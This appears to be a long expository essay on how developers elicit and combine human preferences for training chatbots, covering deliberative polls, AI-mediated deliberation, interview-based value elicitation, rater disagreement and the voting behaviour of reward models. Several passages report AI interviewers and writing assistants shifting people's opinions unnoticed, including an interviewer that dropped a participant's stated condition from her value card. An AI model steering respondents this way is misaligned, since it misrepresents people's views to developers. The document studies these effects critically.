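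Which answers should count depends on why people's answers changed. If people were getting tired, the developer should prefer their earlier answers, which they gave while considering all the information. If they were still working out what they thought, the developer should prefer their later ones. Training methods exist for both situations. Some limit the influence of random errors and others give recent choices more weight, but the developer has to know why the answers changed before choosing a method.

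Someone who wavers because the options seem equally good doesn't need a correct answer picked out for them, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients do care about the outcome. A system that treats one arbitrary pick as a firm preference could refuse a kidney to every patient like the one not picked, even though the person would have been equally happy to choose that patient. It would be more accurate to record the indifference and settle the case by a fair rule, such as a lottery.

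The time between the two answers also matters. Two weeks is long enough to detect shifts in mood and wavering, but short for a change in values. A follow-up to PRISM asked participants about statements they had written two years earlier. Over two years, a different answer is more likely to reflect something the person has experienced, so a developer has less reason to treat it as an error.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed their answer, even with hundreds of choices. They recommend asking people for their reasons and, in some cases, pointing out the inconsistency to them. A participant who favoured patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday could look at both choices and say that waiting time had come to seem more important, that Thursday's choice was a mistake, or that they still can't decide.

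## Helping people reach considered answers

A participant in the kidney studies who tries to explain two conflicting choices is working out what they think. Before respondents answer, a developer can help them do this by giving them relevant facts or time to think, asking for their reasons, having them discuss the question with other people, or having an interviewer ask follow-up questions. The aim is to learn people's considered values instead of their first reactions.

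Extra thought can also make answers worse. Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, after asking some of them to explain what they liked or disliked about each one (*Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, 1993). Those who gave reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over a print of a famous painting, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. The researchers suggested that people who have to give reasons rely on whatever is easiest to put into words.

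A developer therefore needs evidence that the extra step improved the answers. Such evidence could be that people give the same answer more reliably when asked again, know more of the relevant facts, or accept a result they would have rejected before. People might enjoy the process and call it worthwhile without any of these changes.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. Organisers survey a representative sample and give participants briefing materials that people on different sides have checked for balance. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator and question a panel of experts. They then answer the original survey again in private, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus.

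In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend event called America in One Room. After the event, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States had fallen from 79% to 40%. Democrats' support for giving every child a government savings bond had fallen from 62% to 21%. Both parties moved away from positions popular on their own side, which makes it less likely that the organisers were steering everyone in one political direction.

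A control group answers the same surveys without deliberating. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% among controls, who only followed the news. The deliberation then accounts for about seven of the 12 points. When Fishkin's team surveyed participants and a control group again a year later, the participants' voting still differed from the controls', apparently because the weekend had made them more interested in politics. That difference doesn't show how many participants kept their new opinions about each policy.

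An experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, helps to separate the effect of discussion from that of the rest of the weekend event. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues had half the participants discuss an airport expansion first and the other half a plan for towns to share tax revenue (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, 2010). They surveyed everyone between the two discussions, so they could compare people who had discussed a topic with people who had only prepared for it. Discussion changed opinions mainly on revenue sharing, which few residents had thought about, and much less on the airport, a familiar local dispute. Many questions about how a chatbot should behave are probably more like revenue sharing, in that few people have thought about them.

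Fishkin's lab, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, now runs polls on AI. For its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. They discussed the use of these algorithms in workplaces, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. If researchers compared only the final answers of participants and control groups, the margin of error for the difference would be about nine percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Measuring how far each person moved from their first answer usually gives a more precise result.

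A second poll, in November 2025, surveyed 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to those uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they preferred to tell the agent about their culture rather than have it guess from their location or language.

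These are useful requests for a company designing an agent, but they don't by themselves show that deliberation changed anyone's mind. An approval step might be just as popular in an ordinary survey. The briefing materials matter more when companies that sell agents help organise the discussion. If the materials took widespread use of agents for granted, participants might discuss only which safeguards to add. Academics and nonprofits, including CIP, checked the materials for balance and accuracy, which reduces that risk.

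A deliberative poll takes hours of each participant's time and covers a limited set of questions, while training a reward model takes many thousands of comparisons. Deliberative polls are therefore better suited to choosing general rules than to producing training data. Several research groups have used language models to do some of the moderator's work and reduce the labor involved.

### Drafting a statement for the group

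The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps a small group find a statement that its members can all accept. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should provide free childcare. A language model drafts several group statements from these opinions, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A simulated election based on these predictions picks a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, the system drafts new versions in response, and the members choose among them.

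Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, which is evidence against the idea that people preferred them for being vague. Members' opinions were closer together after the process, which did not happen in groups that just exchanged opinions without a mediator.

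The study gives good evidence that the statements were widely acceptable. But the developers had trained the system to produce statements that people would endorse, so endorsement mainly shows that the training worked. The system doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief could agree on a statement that repeats it. A developer could combine the two methods by giving participants balanced information before they write their opinions.

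### Interviewing one person at a time

Other systems interview people individually. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas, 2023) describes an approach called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model invents cases for the person to judge, or asks yes-or-no or open-ended questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. If someone says that stealing bread is acceptable only when a person is starving, the model might ask whether it matters that the baker is poor.

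The researchers tested GATE with nearly 400 people on three subjects: which articles someone would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person answered questions for five minutes, and another model then used the answers to predict that person's judgments of new cases. Its predictions were often better than those based on instructions people had written or examples they had labelled. Participants also found the interview less tiring than writing instructions and said it raised points they hadn't thought of.

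People leave things out of written instructions, as Ellis and Huang's participants did, and an interviewer can ask about what's missing. GATE is therefore good evidence that follow-up questions help people describe their preferences. GATE wasn't designed to test whether their answers would be the same a month later. An interview may also change someone's opinion, rather than just record it, by raising a point they hadn't thought of.

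Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, set out to help people form their preferences as well as describe them. In their first study, 21 people from a Canadian university watched clips of a simple game in which a blue character picks apples among three grey ones, each with its own orchard. They judged whether the blue character was behaving respectfully.

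The system first chose clips that were as varied as possible, and the participant judged each one and explained why. GPT-3.5 then listed features the participant might be using, such as whether the blue character stayed in its own orchard, and others to consider. The participant said which ones mattered. Seven of the 21 participants then changed their definition enough to go through the clips again.

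Next, the system looked for the clip it was least sure about. It measured uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities the model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". If they are 0.95 and 0.05, U is 0.1. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9, so asking about that clip should tell the system more. The participant's explanation joined the rest of the conversation, and the language model used all of it to judge new clips. The result is a personal reward model written in words.

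The version with the reflective dialogue matched the participants' own judgments 68% of the time, compared with 59% for the version without it. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas from the Moral Machine, and the scores were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. With so few people, the true size of that gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

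The dialogue wasn't always the best use of people's time. In the second study it took about 18 minutes on average, while labelling 50 dilemmas took 12. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels, or about seven minutes' work, reached 79%. The dialogue did better for respectful behaviour, where a network trained on 30 labels reached only 59%. Participants disagreed more about respect than about the dilemmas, and they used 12 different features to judge it. A dialogue seems most worthwhile when people use the same word to mean different things.

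The study also doesn't establish why the reward model predicted people better after the dialogue. The model may have captured views they already held, or they may have adopted ideas that the system suggested. Participants labelled the test clips after talking to the system, and Blair and colleagues report that its suggestions "actively shaped" their definitions of respect. Labels from before the conversation, or from people who had talked about something else, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

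### From a user's question to a moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use interviews to build a shared guide for a chatbot. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, where paying attention to them is part of living well and not just a means to an end. For example, when someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, looking for one quiet enough for a close conversation expresses a value, but checking that it is open does not.

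Moral graph elicitation starts with a question that a user might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and wanted to know what to do. A participant replied that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion was murder. GPT-4, acting as interviewer, prompted the participant for a personal experience. The participant said she had once thought she was pregnant, had been scared, and would have had an abortion. Since then her faith had matured and she had changed her mind. She now tried to consider other people's feelings and looked to the Bible for guidance.

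The interviewer turned this into a values card, a short description of what ChatGPT should pay attention to. Under this card, titled "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card listed situations where those beliefs guide decisions, "feelings of loyalty and blessing", actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them.

The next step links the card to another participant's card. A link means that most people who judged the pair thought one value wiser than the other in a particular context. By "wiser", the researchers mean that someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. "Religious Adherence" ended up in a part of the graph where the highest-ranked card was "Faith-anchored personal growth".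 Under that card, ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and their conscience.

The researchers then use PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, to find the top value in each context. Suppose one participant judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. If we only count votes, A and D tie with one each. PageRank passes some of A's support on to D, so with the usual settings B receives about 18% of the total score, A about 34% and D about 47%. This ranking assumes that D is wiser than B, though nobody compared them.

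PageRank may give more weight to uncommon knowledge. Among 60 interviews with people who had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", at 22%. As more participants judged links between values, this value rose to the top by PageRank but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without choosing experts in advance. However, this evidence comes from a single value, which only about 13 of the 60 interviews produced.

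Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. When shown their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% said its position was fair. About 75% said they had gained respect for other participants. On every relevant question, participants rated the process more highly than did two comparison groups that voted on short statements, as in Collective Constitutional AI.

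These mostly measure acceptance and satisfaction, which matter if the public is to trust the result. But people can accept a card's position as fair without adopting the value ranked above it. The researchers didn't question people again later, so the study can't show that the values on the cards were more stable than ordinary answers.

They also report that the graph was coherent, with only one small cycle, such as people judging A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. But the graph had only 100 links among its 85 values. These links covered at most 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs, so there were few chances for a contradiction to appear.

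### Whether the interviewer supplies the answer

The main objection to these methods is that an interviewer may create the value it reports. The abortion interview shows how this can happen. The card includes loyalty and blessing, which the participant never mentioned, but omits fear and other people's feelings, which she did. The interviewer asked whether reading the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she repeated both phrases back.

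She also objected to the card, saying it should apply only to Christians because helping a Muslim or Buddhist follow their religion would violate her own beliefs. The interviewer replied that the card would guide ChatGPT only in conversations with her, although the study was meant to build a guide for a model that many people use. She eventually agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the card went forward without that condition. The researchers count the card as a less ideological version of what she had said, although she had explicitly refused to endorse its value for everyone.

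The links raise a similar problem, because people judge them by reading a story GPT-4 wrote. For a question about a boy who won't do his homework, one link runs from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". In the story, someone who pushed themselves to stick to routines feels exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat about astronomy makes them curious, and they study for hours without needing discipline. Most readers would find it hard to prefer discipline after reading this story.

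GPT-4 could just as easily have written a story about someone whose curiosity led to 12 unfinished projects, until a strict routine helped them complete one. If readers of that story judged discipline wiser than curiosity, the link would reflect the story more than people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories could pass on the model's biases and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple way to find out would be to show each story to half the participants and its reverse to the other half.

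Experiments outside value elicitation show that AI systems can change opinions without people noticing. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short text on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and they were about twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. In a survey afterwards, their own opinions had also shifted towards that side, and most hadn't noticed that the assistant was biased.

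Conversation can have larger effects. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to language models about political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). The models were most persuasive when their replies included many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The study used models to persuade, whereas an interviewer is supposed to listen, so the size of the effect may be different in an interview. Still, a respondent who has just heard many confident claims may feel better informed than they are.

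Human moderators can influence people too. Robert Luskin and colleagues looked for this in 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 combinations of a discussion group and an issue (*Deliberative Distortions?*, 2022). They found no regular tendency for groups to become uniform, move to extremes or adopt the views of their more privileged members. This is reassuring about deliberative polls with balanced materials and trained moderators, but it provides little evidence about an AI interviewer that suggests ideas in private.

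The usual reply to the objection is that no question is neutral. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a developer could ask about endless comparisons and has to pick a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, the developer might ask about telling a painful truth or keeping a promise under pressure. Choosing those questions requires an idea of what integrity is. A plain survey also influences people, as the experiments on wording and order show, and it gives them less chance to object.

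This reply succeeds against anyone who treats a plain survey as neutral, but it doesn't make every influence acceptable. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish value changes that a person would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. A claim about rents that changes someone's opinion of a business plan is a good influence if it is true and the person can check it. An interviewer that drops a condition from someone's answer has changed the result without giving them any reason to change their mind.

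### A fair test of a facilitator

A developer can measure this influence by assigning people to different facilitators at random. Suppose the question is whether a health chatbot should tell an anxious user that a lump could be cancer. The developer asks 2,000 people, then divides them into four groups of 500. One group has no conversation, and another reads a balanced leaflet. The other two talk to AI interviewers, one designed by people who favour frankness and the other by people who favour gentleness. The developer tells both design teams to be fair. Everyone answers the question again straight afterwards and a month later.

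| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both interviewed groups move the same way, and the controls don't | People respond to something that doesn't depend on which interviewer they had |
| Each group moves towards its interviewer's side | The interviewers supply part of the answer |
| The groups move and return to their starting point within a month | The conversation had only a passing effect |
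| The leaflet changes answers as much as the interviews | The information matters more than the conversation |
| The controls move just as much | The news, or answering the survey, changed people's minds |

Suppose support for frankness starts at 50% in all four groups. After the conversations, it is 51% among the controls, 68% with the first interviewer and 54% with the second. The interviewed groups average 61%, ten points above the controls, so talking about the question seems to increase support. But the 14-point gap between the interviewers is larger than that increase, and well above the margin of error of about six points. A developer shouldn't report 61% as what people think on reflection, because a third interviewer might produce a quite different figure.

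If the two groups were at 60% and 59% a month later, the developer could be more confident that the increase was real and that the interviewers' influence had faded. A lasting change isn't enough evidence, though, because persuasion can last too. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% for at least two months (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024). The model was correcting false beliefs, but the effect of a misleading argument might also last. The developer should therefore test whether people know the relevant facts and have someone check what the interviewers told them.

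Two interviewers might also agree because they share a bias. Zhang and colleagues found that language models often lean towards the same values, so two interviewers built on them could push everyone towards those values. At least one interviewer should be a person, or a model with clearly different values.

The developer needs more participants for group discussions because people in the same group influence one another. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45 times as large as it would be if the same number of people were interviewed separately. The 500 people in each condition then give an estimate only about as precise as 345 separate interviews would.

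Participants in the test should also see the final record of their views and be able to correct it. Someone other than the interviewer could ask them whether the record leaves anything out and whether they would accept it as guidance for other users. In the abortion interview, the second question would have kept the participant's condition in the record.

### Whether people want AI to follow a process of reflection

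Developers could have an AI system follow the results of a process for resolving disagreements, such as democracy or a long debate, instead of training it on people's current opinions. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) called such processes reflection procedures and asked roughly 1,000 American online workers whether they would support them.

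Respondents disagreed strongly about issues such as abortion, and more than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their moral beliefs in the next ten years. They were more open to letting a process decide. On average, they agreed that good policy could come from democracy, from a debate between well-intentioned experts, or from thinking about an issue for a long time. Support was higher when they imagined a future society of very intelligent, well-informed and well-meaning people. It fell when they were told to assume that the process would reach the opposite of their own view on abortion, but on average they still favoured six of the seven processes, all except going by what friends and family agree with.

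People may have agreed partly because the statements sounded reasonable and agreeing is easy. They also tended to expect that each process would bring society closer to their own views, and the more strongly they expected this, the more they supported the process. Imagining a defeat when answering a survey is much easier than accepting a real one. The sample also wasn't representative of the country.

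Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested their result with a second survey. They report that changes in wording made little difference, but support fell when the decision-makers' moral or political views differed from the respondent's, or when the question reminded respondents that people have flaws. It fell much further when benevolent AI systems made the decisions instead of benevolent humans. Respondents seemed willing to trust a process as long as they trusted whoever ran it.

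In a third survey, published in March 2023, Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn asked 1,000 Americans what instructions they would want for a very capable AI assistant, government adviser or robot. Letting the company decide was the least popular option. Following the users' own values was popular for an assistant but unpopular for a government adviser. The most popular instruction told the AI to think about many possible outcomes and choose the one it believed best for society.

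The researchers saw this as support for reflection procedures. *Aligned with who?*, a forum post about the survey, notes that this result is in tension with the earlier one, because the winning instruction seems to give the AI the most power to decide. The results may differ because the earlier question described a world in which AI systems made all the decisions, while this one described a single product.

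The wording may also explain much of the result. "Best societal outcome" is hard to oppose, and each respondent can imagine an outcome they would like. The instruction also leaves all the reflecting to the AI. Another option on the list, under which the AI would do what it believed its users would do if they had a very long time to think, was a closer test of reflection. Even that option relies on the AI's guess, and users would have no chance to say whether it was right.

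## Interpreting disagreement and combining the answers

Suppose four people compare two replies to a user who asks how to discipline a dog. Reply A says that hitting a dog is never acceptable and explains how to train it with rewards. Reply B gives the same training advice and then lists some mild physical punishments. Two people pick A and two pick B.

When annotators choose different replies to a user's question about hitting a dog, one of them may have clicked on the wrong reply. They may have pictured different dogs, because the user didn't say whether it was a puppy that chews shoes or an adult that bites children. They may understand "helpful" differently, with some choosing the reply that answers the question and others the one that would do the most good. Or they may disagree about whether it is wrong to hit a dog. The recorded choices look the same in all four cases, but each should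 be handled differently.

| Source of disagreement | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | People change their answer when asked again, or correct it when they see it | Correct or drop the answer |
| Ambiguous item | People describe different situations, and agree once the developer adds the missing detail | Add the detail, or train the chatbot to ask for it |
| Different readings of a word | People explain the word differently, and agree once the question defines it | Define the word, or ask about each meaning separately |
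| Conflicting values | People keep their answers after all of this and can explain why others disagree | Keep the answers apart and choose openly how to combine them |

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which hides the right label, from signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences. It recommends fixing the causes of noise and analysing the signal. Noise and signal can be hard to tell apart. Xu and Jurgens point out that people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. This can look like a conflict of values until someone supplies the missing context.

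A developer can test these explanations by randomly assigning people to fuller versions of the question. Suppose 50% of people pick B on the original question, 35% pick it when told that the dog is a puppy, and 25% pick it when also told that "helpful" means good for both the user and the dog. If nearly everyone in that last group who picked B does so again a week later, about a quarter of people probably prefer B for reasons other than the missing detail or the wording.

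The definition may have hidden a conflict of values, though. Someone who thinks owners should decide how to treat their own dogs may pick A only because they are now instructed to consider the dog. The developer should ask people whether they accept the definition before concluding that they agree with each other.

### Whether a question means the same thing to everyone

Whole groups can also understand a question differently, in which case it lacks measurement invariance. Researchers usually test for this by checking first that the same questions belong together in each group, then that a given change in attitude moves the answers by the same amount in each group, and finally that people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, whichever group they are in. Unless the questions pass the last check, a difference between two groups' averages may reflect only how they use the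 words or the scale.

Suppose a developer asks users in two countries ten yes-or-no questions about a chatbot, including whether it is "helpful". In the first country 59% say it is, compared with 41% in the second. The second country's users may be less satisfied, or the translated word may set a higher standard. To find out, the developer compares people from the two countries who gave the same number of positive answers to the other nine questions.

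| Positive answers to the other nine | Share of users, first country | Share of users, second country | Call it helpful, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 to 6 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 7 to 9 | 50% | 20% | 80% |

In this table, equally satisfied users call the chatbot helpful equally often in both countries. The whole 18-point gap comes from the first country having more satisfied users. If users with the same score had answered differently, for example 50% yes in one country and 30% in the other, the question would show differential item functioning (DIF). DIF means that people from two groups answer a question differently even though they are alike in what the questions are meant to measure.

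A common test fits this formula to everyone's answers:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b·S + c·G + d·S·G

P is the probability that a person says the chatbot is helpful, S is the person's satisfaction as measured by their score on the other questions, and G is 0 for one country and 1 for the other. If c and d are both zero, equally satisfied people are equally likely to say yes in either country. If only c differs from zero, people in one country are more likely to say yes at every level of satisfaction. If d differs from zero, the gap between the countries depends on how satisfied people are.

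Stephen Cole and colleagues found differential item functioning (DIF) in a questionnaire about depression (*Test of item-response bias in the CES-D scale*, 2000). Among people with the same overall symptoms, women had about twice the odds of men of giving a higher answer about crying spells. A researcher who relied on that question would exaggerate the difference in depression between women and men.

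Differential item functioning (DIF) tests can't detect a habit that affects every question equally. If people in one country say yes more readily to everything, their scores on the other questions rise too, and the comparison looks fair. Gary King and colleagues dealt with this by having people rate fictional characters as well as themselves (*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, 2004). Respondents in China reported having more say in government than respondents in Mexico did. But relative to the same fictional characters, the Chinese respondents placed themselves lower than the Mexican respondents did.

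A developer could similarly have everyone rate a few identical replies and use those ratings to correct for differences in how groups use the scale. This works if the groups see the same qualities in those replies. If they disagree about whether the replies are any good, the correction would remove the difference the developer wants to measure. A differential item functioning (DIF) test also doesn't explain what a group took a word to mean, so the developer still has to ask some of its members.

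### What people disagree about when they rate chatbots

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of chatbot replies. In MultiPref, four people compared the two replies in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs. People preferred different replies in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, after the researchers left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

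The researchers read samples of these disagreements and identified ten causes. A disagreement can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
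| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and received one reply of 356 words and another of 53. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One reply introduced itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so resolving the disagreement requires finding out what the user wanted.

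Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes, not their mistakes. Their evidence is limited because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters for their reasons. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 examples from each dataset, their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.58, well below a perfect 1.

Some of the disagreement could also come from people who waver. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, roughly what we would expect if each person gave their usual answer 86% of the time, as in the hard kidney cases. Four such people who all usually prefer the same reply would agree on only about 55% of pairs (0.86⁴ + 0.14⁴). They would disagree on the other 45%, which is more than the 39% in MultiPref.

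Disagreement is less likely to come from people wavering between replies when they strongly prefer opposite ones, as they did on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. A developer could distinguish wavering from settled taste by repeating some of the pairs, since people with a settled taste for short replies should choose them again.

Standard reward models' scores don't reflect these disagreements. Ideally, a reward model would give two replies similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between scores was smaller for a strongly disputed pair than for one on which people agreed. With standard reward models, it was smaller only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A language model used as a judge was no better at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones. In MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of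 the disputed pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones.

### When more than one reply is acceptable

People can also seem to disagree because the question lets them choose only one reply. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Many people might accept either answer, but training that keeps only the winning answer would teach the chatbot to favour it.

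The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the three replies to each prompt and could accept any number of them. In 70% of cases they accepted more than one. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more of the three people. The researchers use the term "hidden consensus" for the replies that a single-winner rule would discard. In one case, everyone accepted a reply with practical advice about a village proverb, and two people also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

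The 79% doesn't show that different ethnic or regional groups accepted the same replies. A majority here means at least two of three individuals, and the researchers assigned people to prompts at random and didn't compare groups. The figure is also about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw. If each acceptance were independent with that probability, at least two of three people would accept a given reply 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such replies.

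Discarding an acceptable reply also does little harm if everyone accepts the winner. People accepted the winning replies in 286 of the 321 individual judgments (89%). New people would probably accept them less often, because these same judgments determined which replies won. A developer has more reason to worry about who rejects the winner than about how many other replies were acceptable.

A larger study could show whether recording only the preferred reply misses one that several groups would accept. Suppose 70% of users belong to one group and 30% to another. The larger group prefers reply A, so A wins a forced choice, but only 40% of the smaller group find it acceptable. Reply B might be acceptable to 85% of each group, but a developer who asked only which reply was best would not learn this.

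### How fitting one reward becomes a vote

Comparisons between several replies can favour a compromise, even though they don't record which replies people find acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when people's choices depend on hidden context, fitting one Bradley-Terry reward ranks replies by their Borda count. With three replies, a person's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none, so a reply that most people rank second can come first overall.

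Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The average points are:

A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If the developer removes C, A wins with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

A reward model behaves in the same way because training adjusts its scores until each reply's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reply with more wins must then have a higher score. A reply's wins against the other replies also add up to its Borda points. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, A has 1.2 Borda points.

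If we fit the formula to this example and set A's score at 0, B's score is about 0.31 and C's is about −1.24. The scores reproduce every reply's total but get the individual comparisons wrong.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Training a chatbot on these scores would magnify the result. With a penalty of 0.1 for drifting from the starting model, a lead of 0.31 multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21. If the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B before training, then afterwards it would give B about 95% of the times it gave either one.

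The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models are more constrained. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this constraint can cause a worse failure, in which a simple reward model ranks a reply below another that every respondent likes less. The model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few parameters, so the other comparisons can outweigh the one on which respondents are unanimous.

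The Borda result also depends on which replies the developer generates. Suppose a language model adds A′, a rewording of A that everyone likes slightly less. The 60% now rank the replies A, A′, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A, A′. With three points for first place, A gets 2.2 points and B gets 1.8, so A now wins. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, which makes this a practical problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that are similar to many others, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

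Raters could exploit the rule too. If the 60% in the original example pretended to like C better than B, their favourite, A, would win with 1.2 points, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. They would have to know or guess what the others prefer. Paid contractors rarely know that, but an organised group of volunteers might.

### What comparisons leave out

Whether B should win depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% would rate A 10 out of 10 and B 9, while the 40% would rate B 10 and A 0. B's average is 9.4 and A's is 6. Now suppose the 60% would rate A 10 and B 1, while the 40% would rate B 10, C 9 and A 8. The rankings are the same, but A now averages 9.2 and B 4.6. No rule that uses only the rankings can choose the better reply in both cases.

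According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the problem disappears if hidden context makes people's ratings vary in much the same way for every reply, because the Borda order then matches the order of average ratings. This could be true of random mistakes. The condition fails for replies such as the one about the Pell Grant, which a few students need badly and the others would rather skip.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far a trained chatbot can fall short of the highest average utility it could have achieved. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of that highest average utility to the average utility the chatbot achieves after training. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility that was possible.

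In their model, each person gives every reply a value between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing one reply over another depends on β times the difference between their values. The higher β is, the more often people choose the reply they value more. If β is 5, someone who values reply A at 1 and reply B at 0 picks A more than 99% of the time, but someone who values them at 0.6 and 0.5 picks A only 62% of the time.

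When each person makes a single comparison, even the best method can have a distortion of at least:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

For β = 5 the limit is about 2.5, so in the worst case people would get about 40% of the possible utility. The limit rises with β because it is harder to tell how much people care when their choices are more decisive. If everyone always picks the reply they like better, a tiny preference and a vital need produce the same vote.

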